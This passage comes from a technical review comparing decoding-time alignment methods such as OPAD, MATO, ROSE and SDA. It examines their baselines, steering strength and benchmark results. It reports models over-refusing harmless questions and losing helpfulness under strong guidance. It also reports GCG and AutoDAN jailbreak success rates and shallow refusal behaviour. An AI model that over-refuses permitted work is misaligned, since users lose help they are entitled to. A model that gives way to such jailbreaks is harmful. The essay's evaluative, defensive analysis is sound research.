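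Xia and Deng tested eight models on five datasets, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They report average net win rates over the base model of 64.4% for helpfulness, 30% for honesty and 11.5% for harmlessness. OPAD's leads are also net win rates, which don't measure how much the scores themselves improved.

The baseline matters most here. Xia and Deng define the base prediction as one made without the instruction, and their ablation describes the base model as "without any alignment". They don't compare SDA with a model that received the instruction and decoded normally. The reported gains therefore combine the effect of asking for something, such as warmth and emotional support, with the effect of amplifying the request. In the PromptCD helpfulness tests, asking alone produced about 20 of the 23 points. SDA's gains could also come mostly from the prompt, and the experiment can't rule this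 out.

Using GPT-4.1 both to set the strength and to judge the result is a smaller problem, because the scorer passes on only one number per question. The instructions give SDA a more direct advantage, because Xia and Deng wrote them from the evaluation criteria and the base model received no such hint. The instruction for summaries asks for one that "would score highly on clarity, relevance, and completeness", which are close to the qualities the judge scores.

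Xia and Deng report scores for all questions and scores that exclude questions with nonsensical answers, which they attribute to the base model. The headline averages also mix the two sets, using filtered scores for helpfulness and honesty and unfiltered scores for harmlessness. With unfiltered scores throughout, the averages are 61.2%, 28.4% and 11.5%, so the mixing changes little overall.

The filter is more worrying. Removing a base model's nonsense answers should reduce SDA's lead, since SDA beats those answers easily. But for Vicuna-13B's helpfulness on the BeaverTails questions, filtering increased the lead from 7.8% to 60.1%. SDA must have lost most of the comparisons discarded there. One discarded answer was a garbled version of the alignment instruction, which the uninstructed model had never seen. SDA evidently broke down fairly often on this model, so the full results are the ones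 to use.

The other tests do not examine the main idea. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding the temperature rule to the guidance gave a further lead of 17.9% in helpfulness and 5.7% in honesty, with a loss of 2.1% in harmlessness. A fixed low temperature might have done as well, but Xia and Deng did not try one, and they did not compare the score-based strength with a constant one. They also varied the maximum strength, using 100 questions from each dataset. The lead in honesty was 23% with a maximum γ of 2, 40% with 3, 19% with 4 and 1% with 5. The differences between neighbouring settings could be noise, but the drop from 40% to 1% is too large to be noise.

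Setting the strength separately for each question is still sensible, since the best γ depends on how far the prompted answer falls short. But SDA scores the answer the model gave without the instruction. A model that ignores users' feelings by default but responds perfectly when asked for empathy would get a low score, and therefore strong guidance, even though it needs none. Scoring the prompted answer would measure the relevant shortfall, and would likewise require one extra answer and one call to an outside model.

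### Choosing a comparison prompt and a strength

On a common scale, the best strengths are fairly close together despite the different models and comparison prompts.

| Experiment | Values of γ | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues, one-attempt programming (CodeGen-350M) | 1 to 2 | 1.1 |
| Sanchez and colleagues, tone of GPT4All | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Dong and colleagues, format and length (IFEval) | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
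| Dong and colleagues, reading level (Qwen-2.5-14B) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Bi and colleagues, all three goals | 1.25, 2, 5 | 2 |
| Xia and Deng, honesty | maximum of 2, 3, 4 or 5 | maximum of 3 |

A γ of 1.5 to 2 is a reasonable starting point. Higher values call for caution, since γ = 3 did worse than prompting in OPAD's own test. The cases that suit a higher γ are mostly requests for a tone or persona far from the model's usual manner, which is expected if the best strength depends on how much of the principle the prompt fails to achieve. Tests that measure only adherence will favour settings that are too strong. In the refusal experiments, the damage showed up only in the count of on-topic questions, so a developer tuning a principle also needs to test something the principle shouldn't change.

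The safest comparison prompt is probably a copy of the principle's prompt that differs only in the behaviour to change. GPT4All's "appropriate" and "sad" prompts come close to this. A prompt that asks for the opposite behaviour is worth trying when subtracting the unprompted predictions makes the model too cautious or too formal, provided the program also applies a plausibility cut-off.

Developers should retune the strength whenever they change the comparison prompt. In the poet example, subtracting the unprompted prediction would need a γ of about 3.7 to raise "Ah" as much as subtracting the encyclopedia prompt's prediction does at γ = 2. In the refusal test, Llama needed a higher γ with the opposite prompt than with the default one. ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding kept α fixed when comparing prompts, so some of the differences they found may be due to effective strength.

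## Comparisons run by other research groups

Two groups have compared their own methods against OPAD, and their results seem to conflict. In one group's tests, most models followed several principles at once slightly better with OPAD than with principle prompting. In the other's, OPAD made models refuse more malicious requests but made their answers to general questions much worse. A third group, which was not proposing a method, tested ROSE, which subtracts the prediction made under an opposite prompt.

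### Four principles at once

Luo and colleagues designed MATO for users who want several things from one answer, such as expertise and simple language. If all the principles share one prompt, the model may follow some and neglect others. MATO therefore also runs the model with each principle alone and computes a separate log ratio for each. It adds up each principle's log ratios over the tokens written so far and treats a low total as a sign of neglect. The weight of principle *k* is

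w_k ∝ (initial weight) · exp( −R_k / τ ),

where R_k is the principle's total and τ controls how easily the weights move. With τ = 1, the setting in the experiments, two equally weighted principles with totals of 2 and 1 get new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. A gap of five gives the neglected principle more than 99% of the weight.

MATO then raises each single-principle prediction to the power of its weight and multiplies these together with the prediction from a prompt containing all the principles. Finally, it uses Amulet's iterations to amplify the difference between this merged prediction and the unprompted one. With four principles, MATO requires six predictions per token.

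The test used 945 questions, each with four principles covering style, the reader's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. For the other methods, Luo and colleagues put all four principles in one prompt. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
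| No principles | 2.58 | 3.66 | 2.78 | 3.36 |
| Principle prompting | 2.78 | 4.19 | 3.07 | 3.97 |
| Linear Alignment | 2.80 | 4.19 | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| Context Steering | 2.59 | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.52 |
| Amulet | 2.31 | 3.79 | 2.06 | 2.92 |
| OPAD | 2.97 | 4.28 | 2.99 | 4.03 |
| MATO | 2.99 | 4.30 | 3.23 | 4.08 |

On Qwen3-8B, prompting raised the score by 0.53 and OPAD added only another 0.09. Luo and colleagues omit error bars because they fixed the random seed, but the scores still depend on which questions happen to be in the test. If the per-question difference between two methods has a standard deviation of around 0.7, which is a guess, the standard error over 945 questions is 0.023. OPAD's lead over prompting on Qwen3-8B would then be real, but MATO's lead of 0.02 over OPAD could easily be chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, OPAD and MATO tied on Qwen3-8B, and OPAD's lead over prompting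 on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.06 to 0.01.

In a separate test, GPT-4o judged how well the answers met the user's original request, leaving the principles aside. OPAD did worse than prompting on all four models.

| OPAD's score minus prompting's | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the principles | +0.19 | +0.09 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Meeting the original request | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.48 |

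For Llama-3.1-8B, this is a poor trade-off. One published example suggests how it can happen. The user wanted a sentence containing the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit", and one of the principles was vivid imagery. With prompting, the model just strung the words together, and with OPAD it produced the same string and added that this was "a vivid description that paints a clear picture". Zhu and colleagues' own sample answers echo their principles similarly.

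MATO scored slightly higher than prompting on the original requests, perhaps because its guidance is gentler than it looks. Suppose the five prompted predictions were all equal to π_c. The exponents in the merged prediction add up to two, so it would be π_c squared. The 80 iterations then amplify its difference from π_0 with a strength of about 1.9, which gives

p ∝ π_c^3.9 · π_0^(−0.9).

This is ordinary guidance at γ ≈ 1.3, below OPAD's usual 1.5 or 2, with the temperature then lowered to about a third. The calculation is approximate because the five predictions differ in practice, but part of MATO's advantage may come from mild guidance and a low temperature. Luo and colleagues did not try OPAD with such settings.

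A separate test of MATO's parts used Qwen3-0.6B and a subset of the questions. The full method scored 2.99, compared with 2.88 without the shifting weights, 2.83 without the amplification and 2.73 without either, so each part seems to help. The shifting weights may matter more when there are many principles. MATO and OPAD both scored 4.33 with two principles, but with six, MATO scored 3.88 and OPAD 3.65. OPAD's lead over prompting was 0.14 with six principles and 0.02 with two or ten.

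On the larger Qwen3-32B, prompting scored 4.24, OPAD 4.57 and MATO 4.63. OPAD's gain of 0.33 over prompting is bigger than on any of the smaller models, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that gains shrank as models grew. It is also odd that, with prompting, the average score on each answer's lowest-scoring principle was 3.92, against 3.23 on Qwen3-8B, when the two models' overall averages were almost the same. Someone should repeat this run before relying on it.

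### Different scores from the same rule

OPAD and Context Steering use the same rule for the current token and received the same combined prompt in this comparison, but OPAD scored 0.28 higher on Qwen3-8B and 0.65 higher on Llama-3.2-1B. Luo and colleagues attribute the weak results of existing methods to treating several principles as a single signal. OPAD and Context Steering both do this, so it can't explain the gap between them. The gap must come from a difference in steering strength, OPAD's term for the previous token, or some other difference in the code.

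Differences in guidance strength may well explain these results. Amulet's recommended settings amount to γ = 5.6, far above OPAD's, and Amulet came last among the guided methods on every model. On three of the four models, it scored below the model with no principles. Luo and colleagues don't report the strengths they used for OPAD, Context Steering or Amulet, so the scores in the table may partly reflect differences in strength rather than in method.

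Amulet is much better regarded in tests of a single, simple preference. Its developers found it the best method in three-quarters of their comparisons. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat it as their main competitor in *T-POP*. They test "creative", "verbose", "concise" and "uplifting" one at a time, with the same reward model Amulet's developers used. A steering strength that suits the word "creative" could easily be too high for four detailed principles.

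*CoSteer* (2025) compares model output with what people actually wrote, which is less common. Qwen2.5-1.5B received examples of a user's earlier writing and had to write an abstract, a product review or a longer post as that user. The baseline labelled "Linear Alignment and Context Steering" multiplies the difference in logits with and without those examples, so it is really Context Steering. It beat ordinary prompting with the same examples on all nine measures of overlap with the user's real text. For abstracts, one of the ROUGE scores rose from 22.0 to 25.6.

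This result is more credible because the method that beat prompting was a baseline, which the developers had no reason to favour. However, the added text was a set of writing samples rather than a written principle. A 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary prompting also beat the guided small model on eight of the nine measures, so a larger model may be a better use of the extra computation.

### More refusals and worse answers

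Halloran tested whether OPAD could stop AI agents with file-handling tools from carrying out harmful requests. The requests would have led to security breaches but avoided the words that usually trigger a refusal. The test used 115 requests, with ten answers to each. Halloran's own method, RAG-Pref, retrieves examples of good and bad responses and adds them to the prompt.

| Model | No method | OPAD | RAG-Pref |
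|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15% | 59% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 43% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 44% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 41% | 64% |

Halloran also tested versions of these models with extra safety training. Overall, OPAD raised the refusal rate in eleven of twelve cases. Most of the increases are far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from amplification, because Halloran reports no results for normal decoding with the principle in the prompt. Part of RAG-Pref's advantage also came from having more information, since it drew on over a thousand examples of the same kind of attack while OPAD had only an instruction.

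A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test. Halloran had harmless tool requests in the training data but did not report how often OPAD refused such requests. To check for side effects, Halloran instead used two tests of general helpfulness. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. In MT-Bench, a judge gives multi-turn conversations a score out of 10. The five models were versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on example answers, and four of them were then trained further on preferences. Each cell gives the score without OPAD and then with it.

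| Further training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.44 / 0.99 | 14.17 / 2.26 | 5.74 / 3.58 |
| DPO | 12.86 / 5.59 | 14.46 / 7.61 | 6.00 / 4.05 |
| PPO | 14.66 / 7.95 | 18.30 / 10.16 | 6.22 / 5.14 |
| SimPO | 10.56 / 7.95 | 16.85 / 8.41 | 5.84 / 3.16 |
| RTO | 31.30 / 9.62 | 36.17 / 10.69 | 6.54 / 4.58 |

OPAD reduced the best model's wins by more than two-thirds and those of the model without preference training by nearly 90%, but RAG-Pref raised the win rates of all five models.

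### A safety prompt with and without contrast

In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods developed by other groups, including ROSE but not OPAD. They also tested Llama 2's standard safety prompt with normal decoding, which is close to a principle-prompting baseline for ROSE. Each cell below gives the percentage with no safety prompt, with the safety prompt, and with ROSE.

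| Measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 68 / 90 / 83 | 99 / 100 / 99 | 91 / 98 / 83 | 88 / 98 / 70 |
| TruthfulQA, correct answers | 49 / 50 / 56 | 32 / 32 / 35 | 31 / 36 / 45 | 41 / 43 / 53 |
| BBQ, unbiased answers | 87 / 77 / 68 | 46 / 42 / 42 | 84 / 74 / 69 | 95 / 92 / 87 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 56 / 52 / 52 | 24 / 22 / 22 | 45 / 28 / 29 | 64 / 56 / 49 |

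TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, BBQ tests for stereotypes, and MMLU tests knowledge of school and university subjects. ROSE improved truthfulness on all four models, and most of that gain came from the contrast. But the models refused fewer harmful requests with ROSE than with the safety prompt alone, and the two Llama 3.1 models refused fewer with ROSE than with no safety prompt.

Some of the safety prompt's extra refusals come from general caution. Mistral refused 9% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions with no safety prompt, 23% with one and 12% with ROSE. The refusal counts are rough because a program made them by searching for set phrases, and it would count an answer containing the word "harmful" as a refusal.

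On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety prompt alone lowered the MMLU score by 17 percentage points, and ROSE scored the same amount below the unprompted model. Without the prompting baseline, this loss would be attributed to ROSE. The contrast caused a clear further loss only on the 70B model. Si and colleagues conclude that methods that act on the output, including ROSE, usually have little effect on usefulness. That understates the MMLU losses, although the prompt explains much of them.

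They also tested resistance to attacks in which a program searches for wording that gets past a model's refusals. On Mistral, the safety prompt cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 78% to 10%, and ROSE cut it to 18%. For the AutoDAN attack, the safety prompt cut the rate from 76% to 61%, and ROSE cut it to 26%. ROSE therefore did better than the safety prompt against AutoDAN but worse against GCG, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The tests used ready-made attacks transferred from elsewhere, so an attacker who searched for wording that defeats ROSE in particular might succeed more often.

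ROSE also roughly doubled the signal of a watermark, a hidden preference for certain tokens that lets a program recognise machine-written text. On Mistral, the share of preferred tokens rose from 31% to 62%. Si and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but it may be a side effect of ROSE's formula. At α = 0.5, subtracting the second set of logits roughly halves the scale of the result, so a watermark that adds a fixed bonus to some logits has about twice the effect. Dividing the result by 1 − α would restore the scale.

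On Llama-2-7B, an average answer took 19.3 seconds with ROSE and 8.6 without. ROSE's answers were about 10% longer, so the time per token almost exactly doubled, as expected when each token requires a second prediction. Peak memory rose by only 4%.

### Why the results conflict

The papers disagree partly because their tests measured different things. Luo and colleagues' main test, like OPAD's own tests, measures how well answers follow the principles, while AlpacaEval and MT-Bench measure how good the answers are. When Luo and colleagues measured something similar to answer quality, OPAD lost to prompting on every model. The two papers therefore agree that OPAD can make answers less useful, but it is unclear why the drop was so much larger in Halloran's tests.

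Answer length is unlikely to explain the drop in win rates, because the length-adjusted win rates fell by similar proportions. For the best model, the two drops were almost identical, at about 70%. The adjustment matters because language-model judges often prefer long answers, so a method that shortened answers would lose on AlpacaEval for that reason alone. Halloran does not report the answer lengths, so many answers may have been so short or so long that the adjustment failed.

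The models' earlier training is also a poor explanation for these results. If it had already taught them to follow the principle, OPAD would have had little to amplify, as in Zhu and colleagues' test of a general principle on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That could explain why OPAD didn't help, but not why it did so much harm. The model with no preference training also lost the largest share of its wins, the opposite of what we would expect if earlier training were the cause.

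The choice of principle could matter a great deal. Luo and colleagues used principles written for each question. Halloran describes OPAD's principle only as helpfulness instructions, without giving the wording. If it resembled the one Zhu and colleagues used for general helpfulness, it told the model to refuse dangerous requests and explain why. Amplifying that instruction could make the model refuse ordinary questions or lecture the user. Counting refusals among the AlpacaEval answers would test this, but Halloran doesn't report a count.

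Excessive guidance strength would explain both of Halloran's findings. Dong and colleagues found that strong guidance increased refusals and lowered accuracy, and they suggest that it disrupts the model's ability to write coherent text. Neither Halloran nor Luo and colleagues report β, so readers can't check this explanation from the papers. Strength alone is a less convincing explanation if Halloran used one of OPAD's standard settings. ROSE's recommended settings are similarly strong, but ROSE changed MT-Bench scores by −1.0 to +0.3 points in Si and colleagues' tests, while OPAD lowered them by 1.1 to 2.7 points in Halloran's. The models and judges differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

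Some results also suggest a problem in the code. Halloran rewrote OPAD's program to process many questions at once and could not get any version to work with Gemma-2-2B-IT, although the formula uses only a model's predictions. With the 14B model, OPAD took 5.4 hours, compared with 1.4 for normal decoding, and used more than five times as much memory per batch. Zhu and colleagues measured twice the time per token and almost no extra memory, and Luo and colleagues also found that the time roughly doubled. Rambling answers or smaller batches could explain some of the extra hours.

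The results would fit well with an error in which the program adds the log ratios of the whole vocabulary at earlier positions, as may have happened with OPAD's previous-token term. These ratios would not cancel, and because Halloran's reward covers the whole answer so far, the distortion would grow with each token. A short refusal might still come out intact, but a long answer would not. This is speculation, but others can check it in the code Halloran has released.

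A simple test would distinguish a coding error from excessive steering strength. As β becomes very large, OPAD's formula reduces to principle prompting, so the program should give the same answers as the prompt alone. Any mismatch would mean the code is wrong. If the answers match, lowering β in steps would show where the AlpacaEval score starts to fall. The large-β run would also supply the prompting baseline that Halloran's tables lack.

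Both papers promote a rival method and neither describes any attempt to tune OPAD, which is a reason to discount the size of their leads over it, but not to dismiss the harm they found. Luo and colleagues' figures are probably the better guide to how OPAD usually performs, because they include a prompting baseline and the running time matches what the formula predicts. Halloran's results are better evidence of how badly an implementation can fail on ordinary questions while its refusal scores improve.

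## Measurements that test the assumptions: token shifts and the log ratio

Win rates combine the effects of the prompt, the guidance strength and the judge, so they can't show why guidance works or fails. Measuring individual token predictions tests the assumptions behind guidance more directly. These are that the model already knows enough to give the wanted answer, that the principle in the prompt has moved its predictions only part of the way toward that answer, and that the log ratio rewards following the principle rather than repeating its wording.

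### What the model already knows

Zhu and colleagues base the first assumption partly on a comparison of aligned models with the pretrained models they came from. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 questions with greedy decoding, then checked how the pretrained Llama 2 ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first and 92.2% ranked in the top three. Results were similar for two other pairs of models, one of which included the Vicuna-7B that OPAD's developers later used. The lower-ranked tokens mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the differences faded as the answer went on.

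However, the pretrained model predicted each token from the aligned model's preceding text, so these figures don't show that it would have produced the same answer on its own. If 7% of tokens differ substantially, a 200-token answer contains 14 places where the pretrained model might have chosen a different token.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured how much such places matter by comparing Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With one training recipe, the two models' predictions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions. The team then had the base model solve competition mathematics problems, but used the trained model's choice of token at some of the positions where the predictions diverged. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's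 level. When the trained model solved the problems, replacing 29 tokens per solution with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to 8%.

Where the two models' predictions diverged, the trained model's first choice was in the pretrained model's top three more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for guidance, which also works by re-ranking tokens. But the team needed a trained model to identify which tokens to change, and a principle such as "reason carefully" might not raise the probabilities of the same tokens.

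The result also depends on the training. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, changed far more of Qwen's predictions than reinforcement learning did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) report the same contrast. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that often promotes tokens to which the pretrained model gave almost no probability. It was more than ten times as likely as other methods to rank first a token whose original probability was below 0.1%. If the leading token has a probability of about 0.9 with or without the principle, guidance at γ = 2 could rank such a token first only if the prompt had already raised its probability about thirtyfold.

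Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from deeper ability. They retrained only the last layer of pretrained Llama 2 models to imitate the chat versions. This layer turns the model's internal state into logits. They also tested Lin and colleagues' prompt for aligning pretrained models, which contains general instructions and three example answers. The table gives percentages for the 7B and 13B models.

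| Test | Pretrained | With the prompt | Last layer retrained | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7 / 6.6 | 4.9 / 17.7 | 14.0 / 22.6 | 23.0 / 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34 / 23 | 41 / 50 | 66 / 55 | 68 / 71 |
| Harmful requests, unsafe answers | 66 / 80 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The prompt removed most of the unsafe answers but did little to improve the 7B model's mathematics. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the pretrained model added the three prices per dozen. Retraining the last layer taught it to set up the solution by multiplying each price by the number of dozens before adding, but it made an arithmetic error, adding $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

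In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply that the hypothesis needs a definition before anyone can refute it. They also see no reason why only changes to the last layer should count as superficial. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score, where the program includes any prompt, training data or added weights.

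By this measure, a small amount of information can improve a model's performance substantially. The pretrained models they tested got between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems right, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs used prompts, which produced only modest gains. Pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or more to reach their best scores. For models that had already received further training, programs longer than about a kilobyte added very little.

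That last result is the most relevant to OPAD, which adds a short principle and one number, usually to an instruction-tuned model. It suggests that a short prompt can bring out such a model's abilities. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models' further training included the training data for both main tests.

Safety training is the clearest example of a superficial change, and it also shows why such a change can be fragile. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the KL divergence between aligned and pretrained models on a set of harmful answers was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. When they started the pretrained Llama-2-7B's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, so the model could already continue a refusal once it was given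 the opening.

The low divergence later in the answers means that safety training had hardly changed what the models would write once a harmful answer had begun. Guidance would have the same weakness if a safety principle's log ratios also approached zero after the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) avoids this pattern by training the model to assess the request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the divergence across the assessment.

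The assumption about knowledge is therefore reasonable for many principles about manner, but not for every principle OPAD's developers used. An instruction-tuned model can probably be sassy if asked. But another of their principles is to give an answer that only a PhD student in the field could understand, and their general helpfulness principle includes avoiding factual errors. Amplifying these could make a small model sound more expert without making it more accurate.

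### How far prompted models fall short

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) collects published measurements of how well models follow instructions. Leading models failed 20 to 40% of the formatting instructions in IFEval, a test from 2023. When instructions conflicted, GPT-4o obeyed the higher-priority one 47% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 20% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the best models now.

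Models still had trouble following long lists of rules in 2026. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, the share of essays that followed every rule fell to zero by 80 rules, even when essays were scored only on the five rules that appeared in every prompt. A model that followed each of those five 95% of the time would follow them all in about 77% of essays, so adding more rules must have made at least some of the five much harder to follow.

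Shorter lists of principles leave less room for improvement. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with four principles per question. With GPT-4o as the judge, 70% of the model's answers scored at least 3 out of 5 on all four principles under ordinary prompting, and OPAD raised this to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged more strictly, giving 47% for ordinary prompting and 50% for OPAD. The share of answers that fell short depends on the judge, but OPAD reduced it only slightly under both.

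Dong and colleagues found that progress has been uneven. When prompted to act as a student who struggles with mathematics, Qwen-2.5-32B still solved 94.5% of the problems, while the newer Olmo-3.1-32B solved only 19%. Guidance at γ = 2 lowered Qwen's score by 50 points and Olmo's by 6. Yet Olmo was no better than Qwen at refusing off-topic questions or writing at a requested reading level.

On IFEval, the two models with the lowest scores under plain prompting gained about one point each from guidance, the smallest gains of the five, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.5 from a higher starting point. These scores don't support what Dong and colleagues also write, that guidance helped most on IFEval where the model had followed instructions least. The pattern does roughly appear in a test of how far one statement about a persona shifts a model's answers on topics such as politics and risk, where guidance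 raised the weakest model's score from 0.60 to 0.71 and the strongest model's from 0.83 to 0.88.

A failure rate can't show whether guidance would help, because a model can break a rule whether or not the rule changes its predictions. Suppose a model would end a sentence with an exclamation mark with probability 0.60 and a full stop with probability 0.40, and the prompt bans exclamation marks. If the ban lowers the first probability to 0.55, guidance lowers it further, to 0.50 at γ = 2 and 0.45 at γ = 3. If the ban has no effect because the prompt contains 80 other rules, the probability stays at 0.60, the log ratio is zero, and guidance changes nothing at any strength.

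Training and other decoding methods can still help in such cases. *SyRuP* (2026), which guides decoding with a reward, outperformed rival methods in several tests of system prompts with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but its gains did not extend to long runs of consecutive successful turns in a conversation.

As models get better at following prompts, a β value that helped an older model could steer a newer one too strongly. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison with prompting whenever they change models, instead of reusing a recommended β.

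### Does the log ratio measure compliance?

Luo and colleagues provide the most direct test. They had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each answer on several principles, using a fixed rubric. Separately, they ran each finished answer through the model that guidance would use, with and without each principle in the prompt, and summed the tokens' log ratios for each principle. They then checked whether the principles with higher totals also had higher scores.

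| Measure (GPT-4o / Claude as judge) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| Best–worst accuracy | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| AUROC | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.76 |

Ranking accuracy measures agreement on the order of the principles, and best–worst accuracy measures agreement on which principles the answer followed best and worst. AUROC is the probability that a higher-rated principle has a higher log ratio than a lower-rated one, so guessing would score 0.5. Luo and colleagues describe ranking accuracy as agreement on the whole order, but they probably counted pairs of principles, because an AUROC of only 0.73 would be surprisingly low if the log ratio put four principles in exactly the right order 69% of the time. If they did count pairs, the log ratio ordered about seven in ten correctly, compared with five in ten for guessing.

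This association is real but fairly loose, and it comes from a slightly different comparison than the one used in guidance. Luo and colleagues compared several principles for the same answer, whereas guidance compares several possible continuations under the same principle. A log ratio could be good at showing that an answer is more concise than it is humorous, yet poor at identifying the more concise of two answers.

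Some of the agreement could also come from the principles themselves. If judges tend to give high scores for harmlessness whatever the answer, and harmlessness principles tend to have higher log ratios than the others, the two measures will agree even if neither is sensitive to the particular answer. Comparing different answers under the same principle would remove this problem, but it would require correcting for length, since Luo and colleagues note that the total log ratio can grow as an answer gets longer.

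Their test doesn't rule out echoing either, because the judge may reward it too. In the earlier example where OPAD called a meaningless string of words "a vivid description", its answer got 2 out of 5 for style, while the string alone got 1. The phrase probably had a high log ratio, so the two measures would agree even though the sentence was no more vivid.

Luo and colleagues tested different wordings of the prompt, and the ranking of the log ratios stayed 91 to 94% consistent. However, they changed only the surrounding instructions and the order of the parts, and kept each principle's name and description word for word. A better test for echoing would exclude tokens that repeat a word from the principle, or a close synonym, and check whether the remaining log ratios still predict the scores.

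### Why a larger shift is not better alignment

Zhu and colleagues plotted how far OPAD and PPO moved Mistral's predictions at each token. PPO's predictions stayed close to the original model's at most positions, while OPAD's moved much further, particularly early in the response. They take this as a sign that OPAD addresses gaps in alignment that RLHF may miss.

PPO's objective penalises moving away from the original model and OPAD's rewards it, which explains most of the difference in size. Lowering β makes OPAD's shift larger still, but in the developers' test β = 0.5 did worse than plain prompting. The larger shift also didn't bring a clear advantage over PPO, since OPAD's six-point lead on HH-RLHF with Mistral was small enough to be chance. The Qwen experiments show that training can triple a model's accuracy while leaving nearly all its predictions unchanged.

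The plot also has no curve for principle prompting, so we can't tell how much of OPAD's shift comes from putting the principle in the prompt and how much from amplifying it. The early peak is ambiguous too. A useful principle should have a large effect early on, because the opening of an answer often sets its tone. But an answer that opens with "As an experienced researcher", as one of OPAD's did, would produce the same peak.

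Zhu and colleagues also plotted the log ratios. The ratios spread widely and lay further from zero for the roles in DSP, but clustered tightly around zero for the general principle in HH-RLHF. The same β therefore changes the output less on HH-RLHF.

A log ratio near zero can mean that the model already follows the principle without being prompted, or that it ignores the principle even when prompted. The win rates suggest that neither was quite true of Vicuna on HH-RLHF. OPAD led both principle prompting and answers written without the principle by about 12 points, so adding the principle to the prompt seems to have helped very little until OPAD amplified its effect. Amplifying small log ratios can evidently improve answers, at least by the standards of a judge whose instructions closely matched the principle. A developer can use the spread of the log ratios to estimate how strongly a given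 β will change the text, but still has to read the answers to judge whether they have improved.
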